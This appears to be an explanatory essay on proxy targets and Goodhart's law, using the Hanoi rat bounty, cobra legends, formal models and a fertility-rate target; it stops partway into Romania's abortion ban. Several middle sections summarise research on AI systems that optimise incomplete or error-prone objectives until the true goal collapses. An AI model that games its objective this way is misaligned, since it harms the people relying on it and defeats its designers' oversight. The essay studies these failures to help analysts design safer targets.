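# Proxy targets in policy design: how they can be met harmfully, and how to map the ways of meeting them

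## What a proxy target is and how it can be met harmfully

Many policies aim at something that is hard to measure, such as good schooling, timely medical care or a city free of disease. That aim is the policy's *goal*. To guide the policy toward it, officials pick a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as an exam pass rate, the number of patients waiting or the number of dead rats. The proxy becomes a *proxy target* when someone attaches a required level, a reward or a penalty to it.

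People can usually meet a proxy target in several ways, some of which hurt the people the policy was meant to help. In one of the better documented cases, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid for rats' tails in 1902.

### The rat bounty in Hanoi

The historian Michael Vann found the case by chance in 1995, in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that he opened a file called "Destruction of Animals in the City" and found about a hundred identical forms with daily totals of rats killed in two districts of Hanoi from April to July 1902. The totals began at a few hundred, often ran between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day passed 20,000. Then they dwindled, and the last form recorded none. Vann found nothing in the file to explain the figures, and he pieced the story together from other archives over the next two decades.

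The French had put modern sewers under their quarter of the city in the 1890s. Bubonic plague was then spreading out of southern China, and researchers had recently worked out that rats and their fleas carried it. Brown rats arrived by ship and train, settled in the sewers and sometimes climbed the pipes into the toilets of French homes. Officials first sent Vietnamese workers underground to kill them, and the workers went on strike. The city also offered the public a bounty. Officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked only for the tails and paid about a penny for each, as Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*.

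Thousands of tails came in, and the health authorities thought the plan was working. After about three months they noticed live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. People in villages on the edge of the city were farming rats for the bounty, and traders were bringing in more from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

The bounty's effect on the number of rats in Hanoi is harder to establish. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann describes French fury that the spending was "actually increasing the number of rats". But the forms he found record dead rats, and he cites no count of living ones in his interviews. His accounts also differ on which scheme produced the high daily totals. On the radio programme Freakonomics in 2012, he attributed the peak of 20,114 rats on 12 June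 to the hired sewer squads, before the public bounty began. In his account to Franceschini, the bounty seemed to bring in hundreds of thousands. All his accounts include the rat farms, so there is good evidence that people met the target by breeding rats. The claim that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty is plausible but unmeasured.

Officials in Hanoi wanted to keep plague from taking hold. They could not count epidemics that did not happen, so they relied on a chain of proxies: fewer rats stood for less plague, dead rats for fewer rats, and tails for dead rats. Each proxy could be met without achieving what it stood for. A tail could come from a living rat, or from one that would never have existed without the bounty. Even a tail from a wild rat that had been killed was weak evidence that the population was shrinking, since a single pair can produce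 35 to 70 offspring a year, according to Saigoneer.

The *lever* is the rule, payment, penalty or power by which a policy acts; in Hanoi it was the penny paid for each tail. The *proposer* is the person or body that puts the target forward, here the colonial authorities. A *responder* is a person, organisation or program that has to meet the target, here anyone in or near Hanoi who wanted the money. A *solution* is any course of action that meets the target, whether or not it serves the goal, so killing sewer rats and farming rats were both solutions. The *solution space* is the set of all solutions open to responders under a given lever, and it changes when the lever changes. If the city had paid sewer workers a flat daily wage and bought no tails, a rat farm would have earned nothing.

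A *harmful solution* meets the target but leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. Whether responders find one depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how capably they search for ways to raise the proxy.

### The cobras of Delhi

A far better-known story is about cobras in Delhi. As the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told it on Freakonomics, a British governor put a bounty on cobras, residents began to farm them, and the government cancelled the payments. The farmers then released their now worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the name "cobra effect" for such reversals in a 2001 book. Vann, on the same programme as Mehrotra, proposed "rat effect" instead.

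There is very little historical evidence for the Delhi story, as Le Breton (2024) also points out in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, reports the most detailed search in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. Its researchers went through nineteenth-century newspapers and government files and found no record from the period of a cobra-breeding operation or of any prosecution. The bounties they did trace were in places such as Madras, Bombay and Bengal.

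Instead, they found a long-lived rumour that people bred snakes for the rewards. In 1873, after paying £15,728 in a year for more than 1.25 million snakes, the Madras government halved its reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reported that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the money, and the same writer said that the scrubland held a practically limitless supply of wild ones. In 1877 the Bombay government declined to raise its rewards because doing so would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no instance of anyone breeding snakes.

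Ten years later the secretary of the Bombay Natural History Society, answering an official inquiry, called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". He attributed the talk of breeding to people who picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, so as to claim the reward if the young were venomous. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser at the India Office in London, argued in 1891 that venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay.

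The Friends of Snakes Society wants economists to drop the term "cobra effect", and a lack of records doesn't prove that nobody ever raised a cobra for the reward. But the naturalists and the doctor who investigated the claim at the time rejected it, and Fayrer had no motive to protect snakes, since he favoured bounties.

A real cobra bounty, tested in Bangalore in 1873 by Dr Edward Nicholson, is a more useful example than the legend. Nicholson offered 8 annas (half a rupee) per cobra, and villagers brought him bags of as many as 20 snakes at a time, according to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012). When he cut the rate to 3 annas, far fewer arrived. He considered what people could do to collect the money and found no rate at which the scheme was likely to work. He concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the cobra population. A high one would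 lead people to search for cobras "in distant places" and keep them "alive until required for the market", so the government would spend without limit while Bangalore had nearly as many cobras as ever. This was a forecast, and he did not report catching anyone doing any of this.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The general idea behind these cases is usually named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he has since called it "a throwaway line in a speech".

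Goodhart had in mind genuine regularities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Sales of rings might predict the number of births a year or so later, because couples buy rings, marry and have children. If a government that wants fewer births then restricts ring sales, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and sales no longer predict births. The link depended on how people behaved when nobody was interfering with ring sales. In Goodhart's own field, McIntyre (2000) notes, such links break down because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset.

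Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, was concerned with damage to the activity being measured. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), he warned that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". School tests were one of his examples. Under ordinary teaching, scores can be a valuable sign of what pupils know, but when they become the purpose of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching gets worse. Campbell had presented a version of the paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, so the two men were working on related problems at about the same time.

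The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She used it in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, and took the idea from Keith Hoskin's 1996 essay on accountability. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more universities expect every student to get one, the less the grade helps tell students apart.

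The three statements describe different failures, though people often treat them as interchangeable, and all three failures occurred in Hanoi. Before the bounty, a severed tail almost certainly meant a dead rat. Once tails were worth money, that was no longer true, as Goodhart's version would predict. Rat catching partly turned into rat raising, which is the corruption of a process that Campbell described. Officials could also no longer judge the campaign's progress by counting tails, which is Strathern's complaint.

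*Goodhart's law*, in the broad sense now common, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target. Neither Goodhart nor Campbell claimed that every target fails, and none of the three wordings gives an estimate of how much pressure a given proxy can take before it loses that link, which is partly a mathematical question.

Economists also have a constructive reply to Goodhart. According to Steele, Robert Lucas argued that a forecast of a new policy can still be sound if it accounts for how rational people will react to it. When no formal economic model is available, policymakers can do this by listing the ways to meet a proposed target and asking which of them people will choose.

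### Four kinds of solution

Solutions can be sorted by their effect on the goal. In a *real improvement*, the goal advances along with the proxy. A catcher who killed a sewer rat and handed in its tail removed one possible carrier of plague. People who propose a target generally have this kind of solution in mind.

*Relabelling* changes the number without changing the underlying condition. When people in Hanoi cut off a rat's tail and let the rat go, a live rat was counted as dead. Something similar may have happened at Fort Benning, a US army post in Georgia that began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail in 2007. A nearby meat processor told Freakonomics that callers had asked him to save them tails, and some of the hunters' forms listed 30 kills on a sandy hill where the army drove tanks. The people Freakonomics interviewed did not think such cheating was widespread. Unlike Hanoi,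 Fort Benning had an independent estimate of the living population. Rob Holtfreter, a researcher at Auburn University, had put it at around 1,000 pigs when the bounty began. A year and a half later, the hunters had reported more than 1,000 kills, but his tracking and trapping data showed that the population had grown.

A responder *shifts the burden* by improving the number in a way that moves the problem to people or times the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose the French had paid for a fall in rat sightings in the French Quarter. Residents could have earned the money by driving the rats into the Old Quarter, where roughly 90 percent of the population lived on a third of the land. Burdens can also move in time. A hospital that has to shorten patients' stays can discharge them too early and readmit some of them later as emergencies.

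*Direct harm* occurs when the act that raises the number is itself damaging. The rat farms are a clear example because their owners bred a carrier of plague beside a city that feared an epidemic. But direct harm does not require fraud. Fort Benning let hunters take free cafeteria waste to bait pigs out of the woods, and the extra food helped the pigs multiply. A drought was ending at the same time, so the bait accounts for only part of the growth. When Mexico City barred cars from the road on certain days according to their number plates, many drivers legally bought a second car, often an older and less efficient one. According to Freakonomics, total driving went up.

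One scheme can combine several kinds of solution. The catcher who released a tailless rat relabelled it that day and left the city to deal with its young a few months later. It is better to record these two effects separately. The kind of solution also does not determine whether it is harmful. Relabelling may waste only the bounty money, or it may do serious damage if officials trust the count and put off other precautions. Even a real improvement can harm people. The sewer workers had to wade through human waste to hunt rats that might have carried plague. Whether the proposer intended, foresaw or missed a harm is a separate question.

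An analyst who receives a proposed target therefore starts by writing down the goal and the proxy, and then lists the ways responders could meet the target. Next, the analyst predicts which of those ways they will choose and weighs the likely harm against the good the target would do. The analyst reports the result without accusing the proposer and suggests changes to the target or the lever. Once the policy is running, the analyst checks how people are meeting the target.

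## When pushing on a proxy starts to damage the goal

Every proxy differs from its goal, but often the difference does little harm. Researchers in computer science, mathematics and philosophy have built simplified models to find out which differences become dangerous as responders push harder on the proxy. The simplest of these models has only two quantities.

### A worked example

Suppose a school's value to its pupils is x + y, where x is how well it teaches the subjects in a national test and y is how well it teaches everything else. Staff and hours are limited, so the school can teach the tested subjects better only by teaching the others worse, and we can write this trade-off as x² + y² = 2. The ministry measures only x and rewards the school for raising it. The school is only an illustration of the algebra, which comes from a reader's comment under *Constructing Goodhart*, an online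 essay on modelling Goodhart's law.

| x (measured) | y (unmeasured) | Value, x + y | y given up per unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.32 | 1.82 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.32 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | no limit |

The last column is x divided by y, which is the rate at which the school loses y as it raises x. At x = 0.5, a small gain in x reduces y by only about four-tenths as much, so the trade is a good one. The rate rises to 1 at x = 1, where value peaks at 2. Beyond that point, the school loses more y than it gains in x. Past x = 1.32, its pupils are worse off than before the ministry stepped in, and at the highest possible score the value is 1.41.

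Nobody in this example cheats, and the ministry sees x rise the whole way. An official who compared the school at 0.5 and at 1 would have sound evidence that higher scores went with better schooling.

Another commenter replaced the equation with x² + y² ≤ 2, which allows for idle resources. A school that starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 can raise x to 1.32 without changing y, which raises its value from 1 to 1.82. Any further rise in x requires a larger cut in y, so the value falls.

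Whether a proxy is safe also depends on the decision it guides. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made. A manager who uses that number to decide how many machines to install will do well, because more machines make more nails of the same size. But using it to choose a mould favours the smallest one, which makes useless nails. The essay also argues that most organisations have already made the improvements that involve no trade-offs, since nobody objects to those, so a new target tends to force trade-offs straight away. That is a sensible starting assumption, though an analyst can often check it by looking for idle capacity.

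### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Trade-offs are only one way that pushing on a proxy can damage the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often act together. The paper gives definitions and small models but few policy cases, so the school prize and the ambulance target below are hypothetical.

In the *regressional* mechanism, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a ministry gives a prize to the schools with the best results in one year. Some winners teach unusually well, some had an unusually able group of pupils, and most had a little of both. If teaching quality and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of a typical winner's lead over the average is luck. The effect shows up the next year, when winners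 slip back toward the average although nothing about them has changed. It occurs with every inexact proxy, but it is usually harmless because the winners are still better than the rest on average. This section later covers the exception, which depends on how large the rare errors can be.

The *extremal* mechanism appears when a target pushes the proxy to a level where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. An ambulance service might find that faster arrival goes with better survival across districts with response times of 8 to 15 minutes. A target of four minutes is below anything the service has observed, and crews may be able to meet it only by driving dangerously. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes: the original relationship may have been a simplification that was accurate only within the observed range, or the world may work differently beyond it. In both cases, policymakers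 can see the risk before the policy starts, because the target falls outside the data that justified the proxy.

*Causal* failures come from acting on the proxy through a route that bypasses the goal, as a government would if it restricted sales of wedding rings to reduce births. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Their scores on two tests then become less closely related, because the teacher has changed one of the things that linked the scores. A teacher who alters the grades breaks the link completely. To detect a causal failure, an analyst can look for a second measure of the same goal that nobody has a reason to push. If the target figure rises and the second measure doesn't change, the improvement probably bypassed the goal.

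The *adversarial* mechanism needs a responder with their own aims. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the responder finds a cause of the proxy that the regulator ignored or treated as fixed, and acts on it. They use the Delhi cobras as their example, but the better-documented rat farms of Hanoi also fit the model, because officials assumed the tails came from the city's wild rats. One sign of this mechanism is a sudden supply from people or places that had no part in the original problem, like the rats that traders brought to Hanoi.

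### Leaving something out of the proxy

In the worked example, the school ran down the one thing nobody measured. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this is bound to happen and how bad it can get. Their model is about designers who give an AI system an incomplete objective, but it would apply equally to a ministry and a school.

People in the model care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy is a score that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. An *optimiser*, meaning any person or program that searches for ways to raise a score, keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

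If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. However low a level of welfare we pick, optimising the proxy will eventually push welfare to that level or below, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the set of feasible states with at least a given level of welfare is *compact* for every such level. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than the given level.

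Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra welfare from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources the increase uses. In the school example, the sensitivities of x and y are 1/(2x) and 1/(2y). They start at 1 and 0.38, so tested subjects are the better use of resources. They are equal at x = 1, and beyond that point untested subjects are the better use, but the school keeps shifting effort away from them. The set is compact if sensitivities shrink toward zero as attributes grow, attributes contribute separately to welfare and to resource use, and each extra unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

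Ruin therefore occurs only if the proxy omits something that matters, resources are tight enough to force trade-offs, the omitted thing can fall very far, and the optimiser keeps pursuing the same objective indefinitely. When all four conditions hold, the choice of search method makes no difference. One remedy, discussed in a later section, is to revise the proxy along the way, which relaxes the last condition.

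Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two into the objective. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The two researchers tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left welfare lower than at the start.

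### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that the missing attributes end at their minimum levels. Neth also points out that the proof requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it counts. The proof therefore applies both to incomplete lists of valuable things and to a proxy that nobody values for its own sake, which officials chose because it used to be correlated with the goal.

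Neth disputes the compactness assumption, which is in one respect too weak to explain why proxies fail. Suppose value is again x + y, only x is measured, the floors are zero, and the feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Maximising x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of 4.25. Someone who started at x = 3 and y = 3, with a value of 6, loses 1.75, while someone who started at x = 2 and y = 2, with a value of 4, gains 0.25. Compactness can't explain this difference, because the feasible states are the same in both cases. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and in practice they may not be.

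In another respect compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the value in the same example so that it can never fall below zero. Compactness then fails, but maximising x still reduces y to its minimum and misses the best outcome.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible value, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. Pushing the proxy to its limit then cannot produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance*, which is stricter, holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Pushing the proxy to its limit then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

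The school that starts on the resource limit at x = 0.5 meets Actual Balance, because its value starts at 1.82 and can be at most 1.41 when y is zero. The school with idle resources starts at a value of 1 and does not meet the condition. Raising its test score as high as possible would still leave it better off than at the start, although stopping earlier would be better still.

Neth also defines two measures of the value lost by maximizing a proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is today's value minus the value at the proxy's maximum, which is 0.41 for the first school. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable value minus the value at the proxy's maximum, which is 0.59. If measuring and rewarding y as well would cost the ministry less than 0.59, in the same units as value, that would be better than pushing x to its limit.

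Actual Balance is easier to use in policy work than compactness because officials can discuss it without mathematics. They can ask whether they would accept the best possible figure if a particular unmeasured thing fell to its minimum. But Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, concern where optimisation ends up. They do not show how fast the decline happens, and a responder who stops early may never reach it.

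### Why rare errors matter

These models of missing attributes contain no random error. To study error, we can write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Optimisation means keeping only the options with M above some threshold, and raising that threshold. We assume for now that the size of the error does not depend on G.

The effect of pushing harder on a proxy depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is an example, since some people own many thousands of times as much as the average. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, because height is light-tailed.

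An option with a very high proxy score must have a large G, a large error, or some of each. If errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a very high score probably comes from both G and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has lighter tails, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the option itself is probably ordinary.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of both results. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal among the options above the bar grows without limit as the bar rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average eventually falls back to the average for all options.

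El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, followed the whole course of the goal for several kinds of error:

| Goal | Error | Average goal as the bar rises | Effect of more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising | Helps |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off | Becomes useless |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed) | Rises, then falls back to the overall average | Becomes harmful |

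The fall in the last row occurs because, under a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. With the decay rate that El-Mhamdi and Hoang used in their graphs, the average excess is two-thirds of the threshold. Suppose an option needs a score of at least 10 to qualify. An excellent option, with a goal value of 1, needs an error of at least 9, and its average score if it qualifies is 16. A worthless option, with a goal value of 0, needs an error of at least 10, and its average score if it qualifies is 16.7. The worst options that qualify therefore tend to have the highest scores.

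Even a strong correlation between proxy and goal can give little protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such errors, a correlation of 0.9 makes it risky to be more selective than about the top half of the options. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives a limit of roughly one option in 50 billion. The rule of thumb doesn't hold in every case. In one of their calculations, where the goal was also heavy-tailed but less so than the error, the harm began only at about one option in four million. When the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

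They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have recently seen. The measure used to choose the system's settings underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. But the setting that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

People responding to a policy can create the large errors themselves. A hunter in Hanoi could catch only a limited number of rats a day, but a rat farm could keep growing for as long as the bounty was paid. If officials had given a bonus to whoever delivered the most tails, it would probably have gone to a rat farmer. The size of the error would then have depended on how harmful the method was, so the assumption that error and goal are unrelated would have been false.

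El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common where the goal is worse. Requiring a higher proxy score then makes the expected goal worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied two other kinds of dependence. When goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, pushing harder on the proxy keeps improving the goal, whether or not goal and error are related. But they also built a case in which large heavy-tailed errors tend to come with low values of the goal. Pushing harder on the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. An analyst therefore has to consider what kind of behaviour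 produces extreme errors as well as how often they occur.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

A proposer might respond by trying to write an objective detailed enough to be safe under any amount of pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a paper on highly capable AI, proves a minimum for how much information that would take.

In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes and gives an agent a proxy for them, fixed in advance. The agent knows its environment and chooses the course of action with the best expected score. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores only the outcome, not how the agent got there.

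They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. A very capable agent with an objective unrelated to anyone's wishes would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result would likely be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

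To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences. D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer, because it takes more bits to single one out. The quantity p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Any single acceptable outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply roughly 1/p fallbacks.

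Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an unrelated objective is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be manageable. Marklund and colleagues have much larger cases in mind, such as an AI agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome in such a case could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

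The theorem assumes that an agent cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other, so learning that a blackout was bad would not help it judge a slightly longer one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement would often remain enormous. The bound still transfers poorly to human responders, because a head teacher already knows much of what the ministry would not want, although some head teachers may ignore it. Marklund and colleagues also make the more practical observation that a designer can usually fix a loophole after finding it, but there are too many possible loopholes to rule out in advance.

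They also prove a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from harmless default behaviour, and a number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the proxy relative to that penalty. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ will give a better result than the default. The only condition is that some of the default behaviours might turn out better than others.

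A crude objective can therefore be useful if the agent pursues it gently. In the school example, any score between 0.5 and 1.32 leaves pupils better off than at the start, even though the ministry never measures y. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not how to find them, and the proxy in a real proposal may not be suitable.

### Questions to ask about a real target

An analyst can turn these results into questions about a proposed target:

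- What do people value that the proxy leaves out, and how far could it fall? If the best possible figure would not make up for that fall, there is a point beyond which nobody should push.
- Do responders have idle capacity? If they do, the early gains may be free. If they don't, something else is paying for them from the first day.
- Has anyone observed the link between proxy and goal at the level the target requires?
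- How would a responder produce an exceptionally high figure? If the easiest route is a counting trick or a harmful shortcut, the best performers on paper deserve the closest inspection.
- What would make responders stop? A fixed threshold gives them less reason to continue than a payment for every unit or a prize for coming first.

The theory can't supply the answers or locate the turning point. A reader's comment under *All I know is Goodhart*, another online essay, shows why. Suppose value is x + 2y, and x starts at 2 and y at 10, so value starts at 22. Officials push x because they have never seen y change and don't realise that it matters. If x and y can add up to at most 20, value rises to 30 when x reaches 10, then falls to 20 as x rises to 20 and y drops to zero. If they can add up to at most 12, even the first increase in x lowers value. If resources are unlimited, officials should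 never stop. Officials would see the same rise in x in all three cases, so they couldn't tell from x when to stop.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need a firm limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance when optimising an AI system's objective will start to damage the goal. They also consider severe failure the plausible default under strong optimisation. The theorems don't establish that, because the outcome depends on how large the errors get and how they relate to harm, which nobody has measured for most real objectives or policies.

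The models also describe a single tireless optimiser, while a real target usually applies to many people with limited time and different skills and scruples. Some will never look for a harmful way to meet the target, and others will find one quickly. To judge a particular target, an analyst needs to know which ways of meeting it are available to those people.

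## Listing every way a target can be met

The quickest way to identify ways to meet a target is to look at how its figure is calculated. Oliver, Lorenc and Tinkler (2019), in *Evaluating unintended consequences*, mention an initiative to increase the number of swims per square foot of pool area, which managers could in theory have met by closing pools. The figure is swims divided by area, so closing the quietest pool raises it, even if everyone who used that pool gives up swimming.

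An analyst can find solutions like this by hand, in four steps:

1. Write the measure as a formula.
2. For each term in the formula, ask who could change it and how.
3. Sort the answers into real improvements, relabelling, shifted burdens and direct harms.
4. Mark whether each answer would advance the goal, set it back or leave it where it was.

In the pool example, a manager could raise the number of swims by cutting ticket prices, which is a real improvement if the goal is more exercise. Staff could also count two swims when a child gets out for a rest and jumps back in, which is relabelling. A manager could reduce the other term, area, by closing a pool, but that leaves some residents with nowhere to swim.

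The top level of the list is complete because the formula depends only on swims and area. Every way of meeting the target, including those nobody has thought of yet, has to change at least one of them. This holds only while the formula stays the same, so if anyone has the power to redefine the measure, the analyst should add a line for that.

The lower levels are never complete. Arithmetic shows that a manager must raise swims or reduce area, but the ways of doing so depend on law, money, technology and ingenuity, so they can't all be derived from the formula. An analyst can delay this problem by splitting a term into parts that must add up to the whole. Recorded swims, for instance, equal actual swims plus counting errors. But eventually the list has to name particular actions, and then it is limited by what the people writing it know. A blank line under each term is a useful reminder that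 something may be missing.

The next section applies these steps to England's hospital waiting list. A birth rate target is a simpler first example because its formula is short and one government has already tried the worst way of meeting it.

### A target for the total fertility rate

Suppose a government wants to raise its total fertility rate from 1.6 to 1.9 within five years. Its stated goal is for people to be able to have as many children as they would like. A government that mainly wanted more workers in 2050 might mark some of the solutions differently.

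The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she had children at the rate recorded for women of that age in one particular year. As a formula:

total fertility rate = B₁₅/W₁₅ + B₁₆/W₁₆ + … + B₄₉/W₄₉

Here B₁₅ is the number of births that year to women aged 15, W₁₅ is the number of women aged 15, and so on up to age 49. Every solution must change at least one B or one W. Leaving twins aside, births equal the number of pregnancies multiplied by the share that end in a live birth, so a government can raise B by raising either one.

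It can also raise B for a few years without anyone having an extra child. Suppose every woman has two children and, for simplicity, has both at the same age. That age is 30 at the start of a decade and falls by 0.1 year per year, reaching 29 at the end. Women who give birth on the first day of the decade were born 30 years before it, and those who give birth on the last day were born 29 years before that day. Their birth dates span 11 years, so 11 years' worth of women have their children within ten calendar years. The rate in each of those years is 2 × 11/10, or 2.2, although no woman has more than two children.

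More generally, if the mean age at birth changes by r years per year and the spread of ages stays the same, the rate equals the lifetime average multiplied by (1 − r). Here r is −0.1, so the rate is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. Once the mean age stops falling, the rate returns to 2.

Demographers call this the *tempo effect*. The UN Population Fund's annual report, *The real fertility crisis* (2025), describes it in the opposite direction, since women in many countries have been having children later. If the mean age at childbirth is rising by 0.1 year per year, women who will each have two children produce a fertility rate of 1.8. When the delay stops, the rate climbs to 2, so a minister who announced a target just beforehand could meet it without any policy.

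A first list for the fertility target might look like this:

| What changes | Who acts, and how | Kind of solution | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wanted pregnancies | The government funds childcare or housing, and couples have a child they had put off for lack of money | Real improvement | Advances it |
| More wanted pregnancies | The health service offers more fertility treatment | Real improvement | Advances it |
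| More wanted pregnancies | The government pays for a baby bonus by cutting support for older children | Shifted burden | Mixed |
| Earlier births | The government limits a bonus to mothers under 30, and couples bring forward children they had already planned | Relabelling | None |
| More unwanted pregnancies | The government restricts contraception, or relatives put pressure on a woman | Direct harm | Sets it back |
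| More pregnancies carried to birth | The government bans abortion | Direct harm | Sets it back |
| Fewer women counted | The statistics office removes women from the register on weak evidence that they have emigrated | Relabelling | None |

A cash baby bonus could go on several of these lines. It might let one couple afford a third child, lead another to have their second a year sooner, and give a husband a reason to press his wife into a pregnancy she doesn't want. An analyst who listed the bonus only as a real improvement would miss the earlier timing and the coercion.

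Some evidence suggests that money keeps people from having the families they want. *The fertility fallacy* (2025), UNFPA's summary of its survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries, reports that about one in five did not expect to have the number of children they would like. More than half said that financial worries, including housing, childcare and insecure work, would probably lead them to have fewer. But these answers don't establish how many more children people would have if the government paid for childcare. UNFPA regards most baby bonuses and short-term help with childcare or housing costs as ineffective. It recommends longer-term investment in housing, decent work and paid parental leave, according to Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025).

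### Romania's abortion ban

Romania made abortion easy to obtain in 1957 but restricted modern contraceptives. By the mid-1960s its doctors were performing about 1.1 million abortions a year, roughly four for every birth. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who came to power in 1965, wanted more births, and in late 1966 his government banned most abortions with almost no warning. The exceptions included women over 45, women who already had several children, victims of rape or incest, and women whose lives were at risk.

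To enforce the ban, the state required women to have gynaecological examinations and charged extra income tax to couples who had no child within two years of marrying, unless a doctor certified them infertile. The security police investigated suspected abortions, and women and medical staff went to prison (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026, *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions*).

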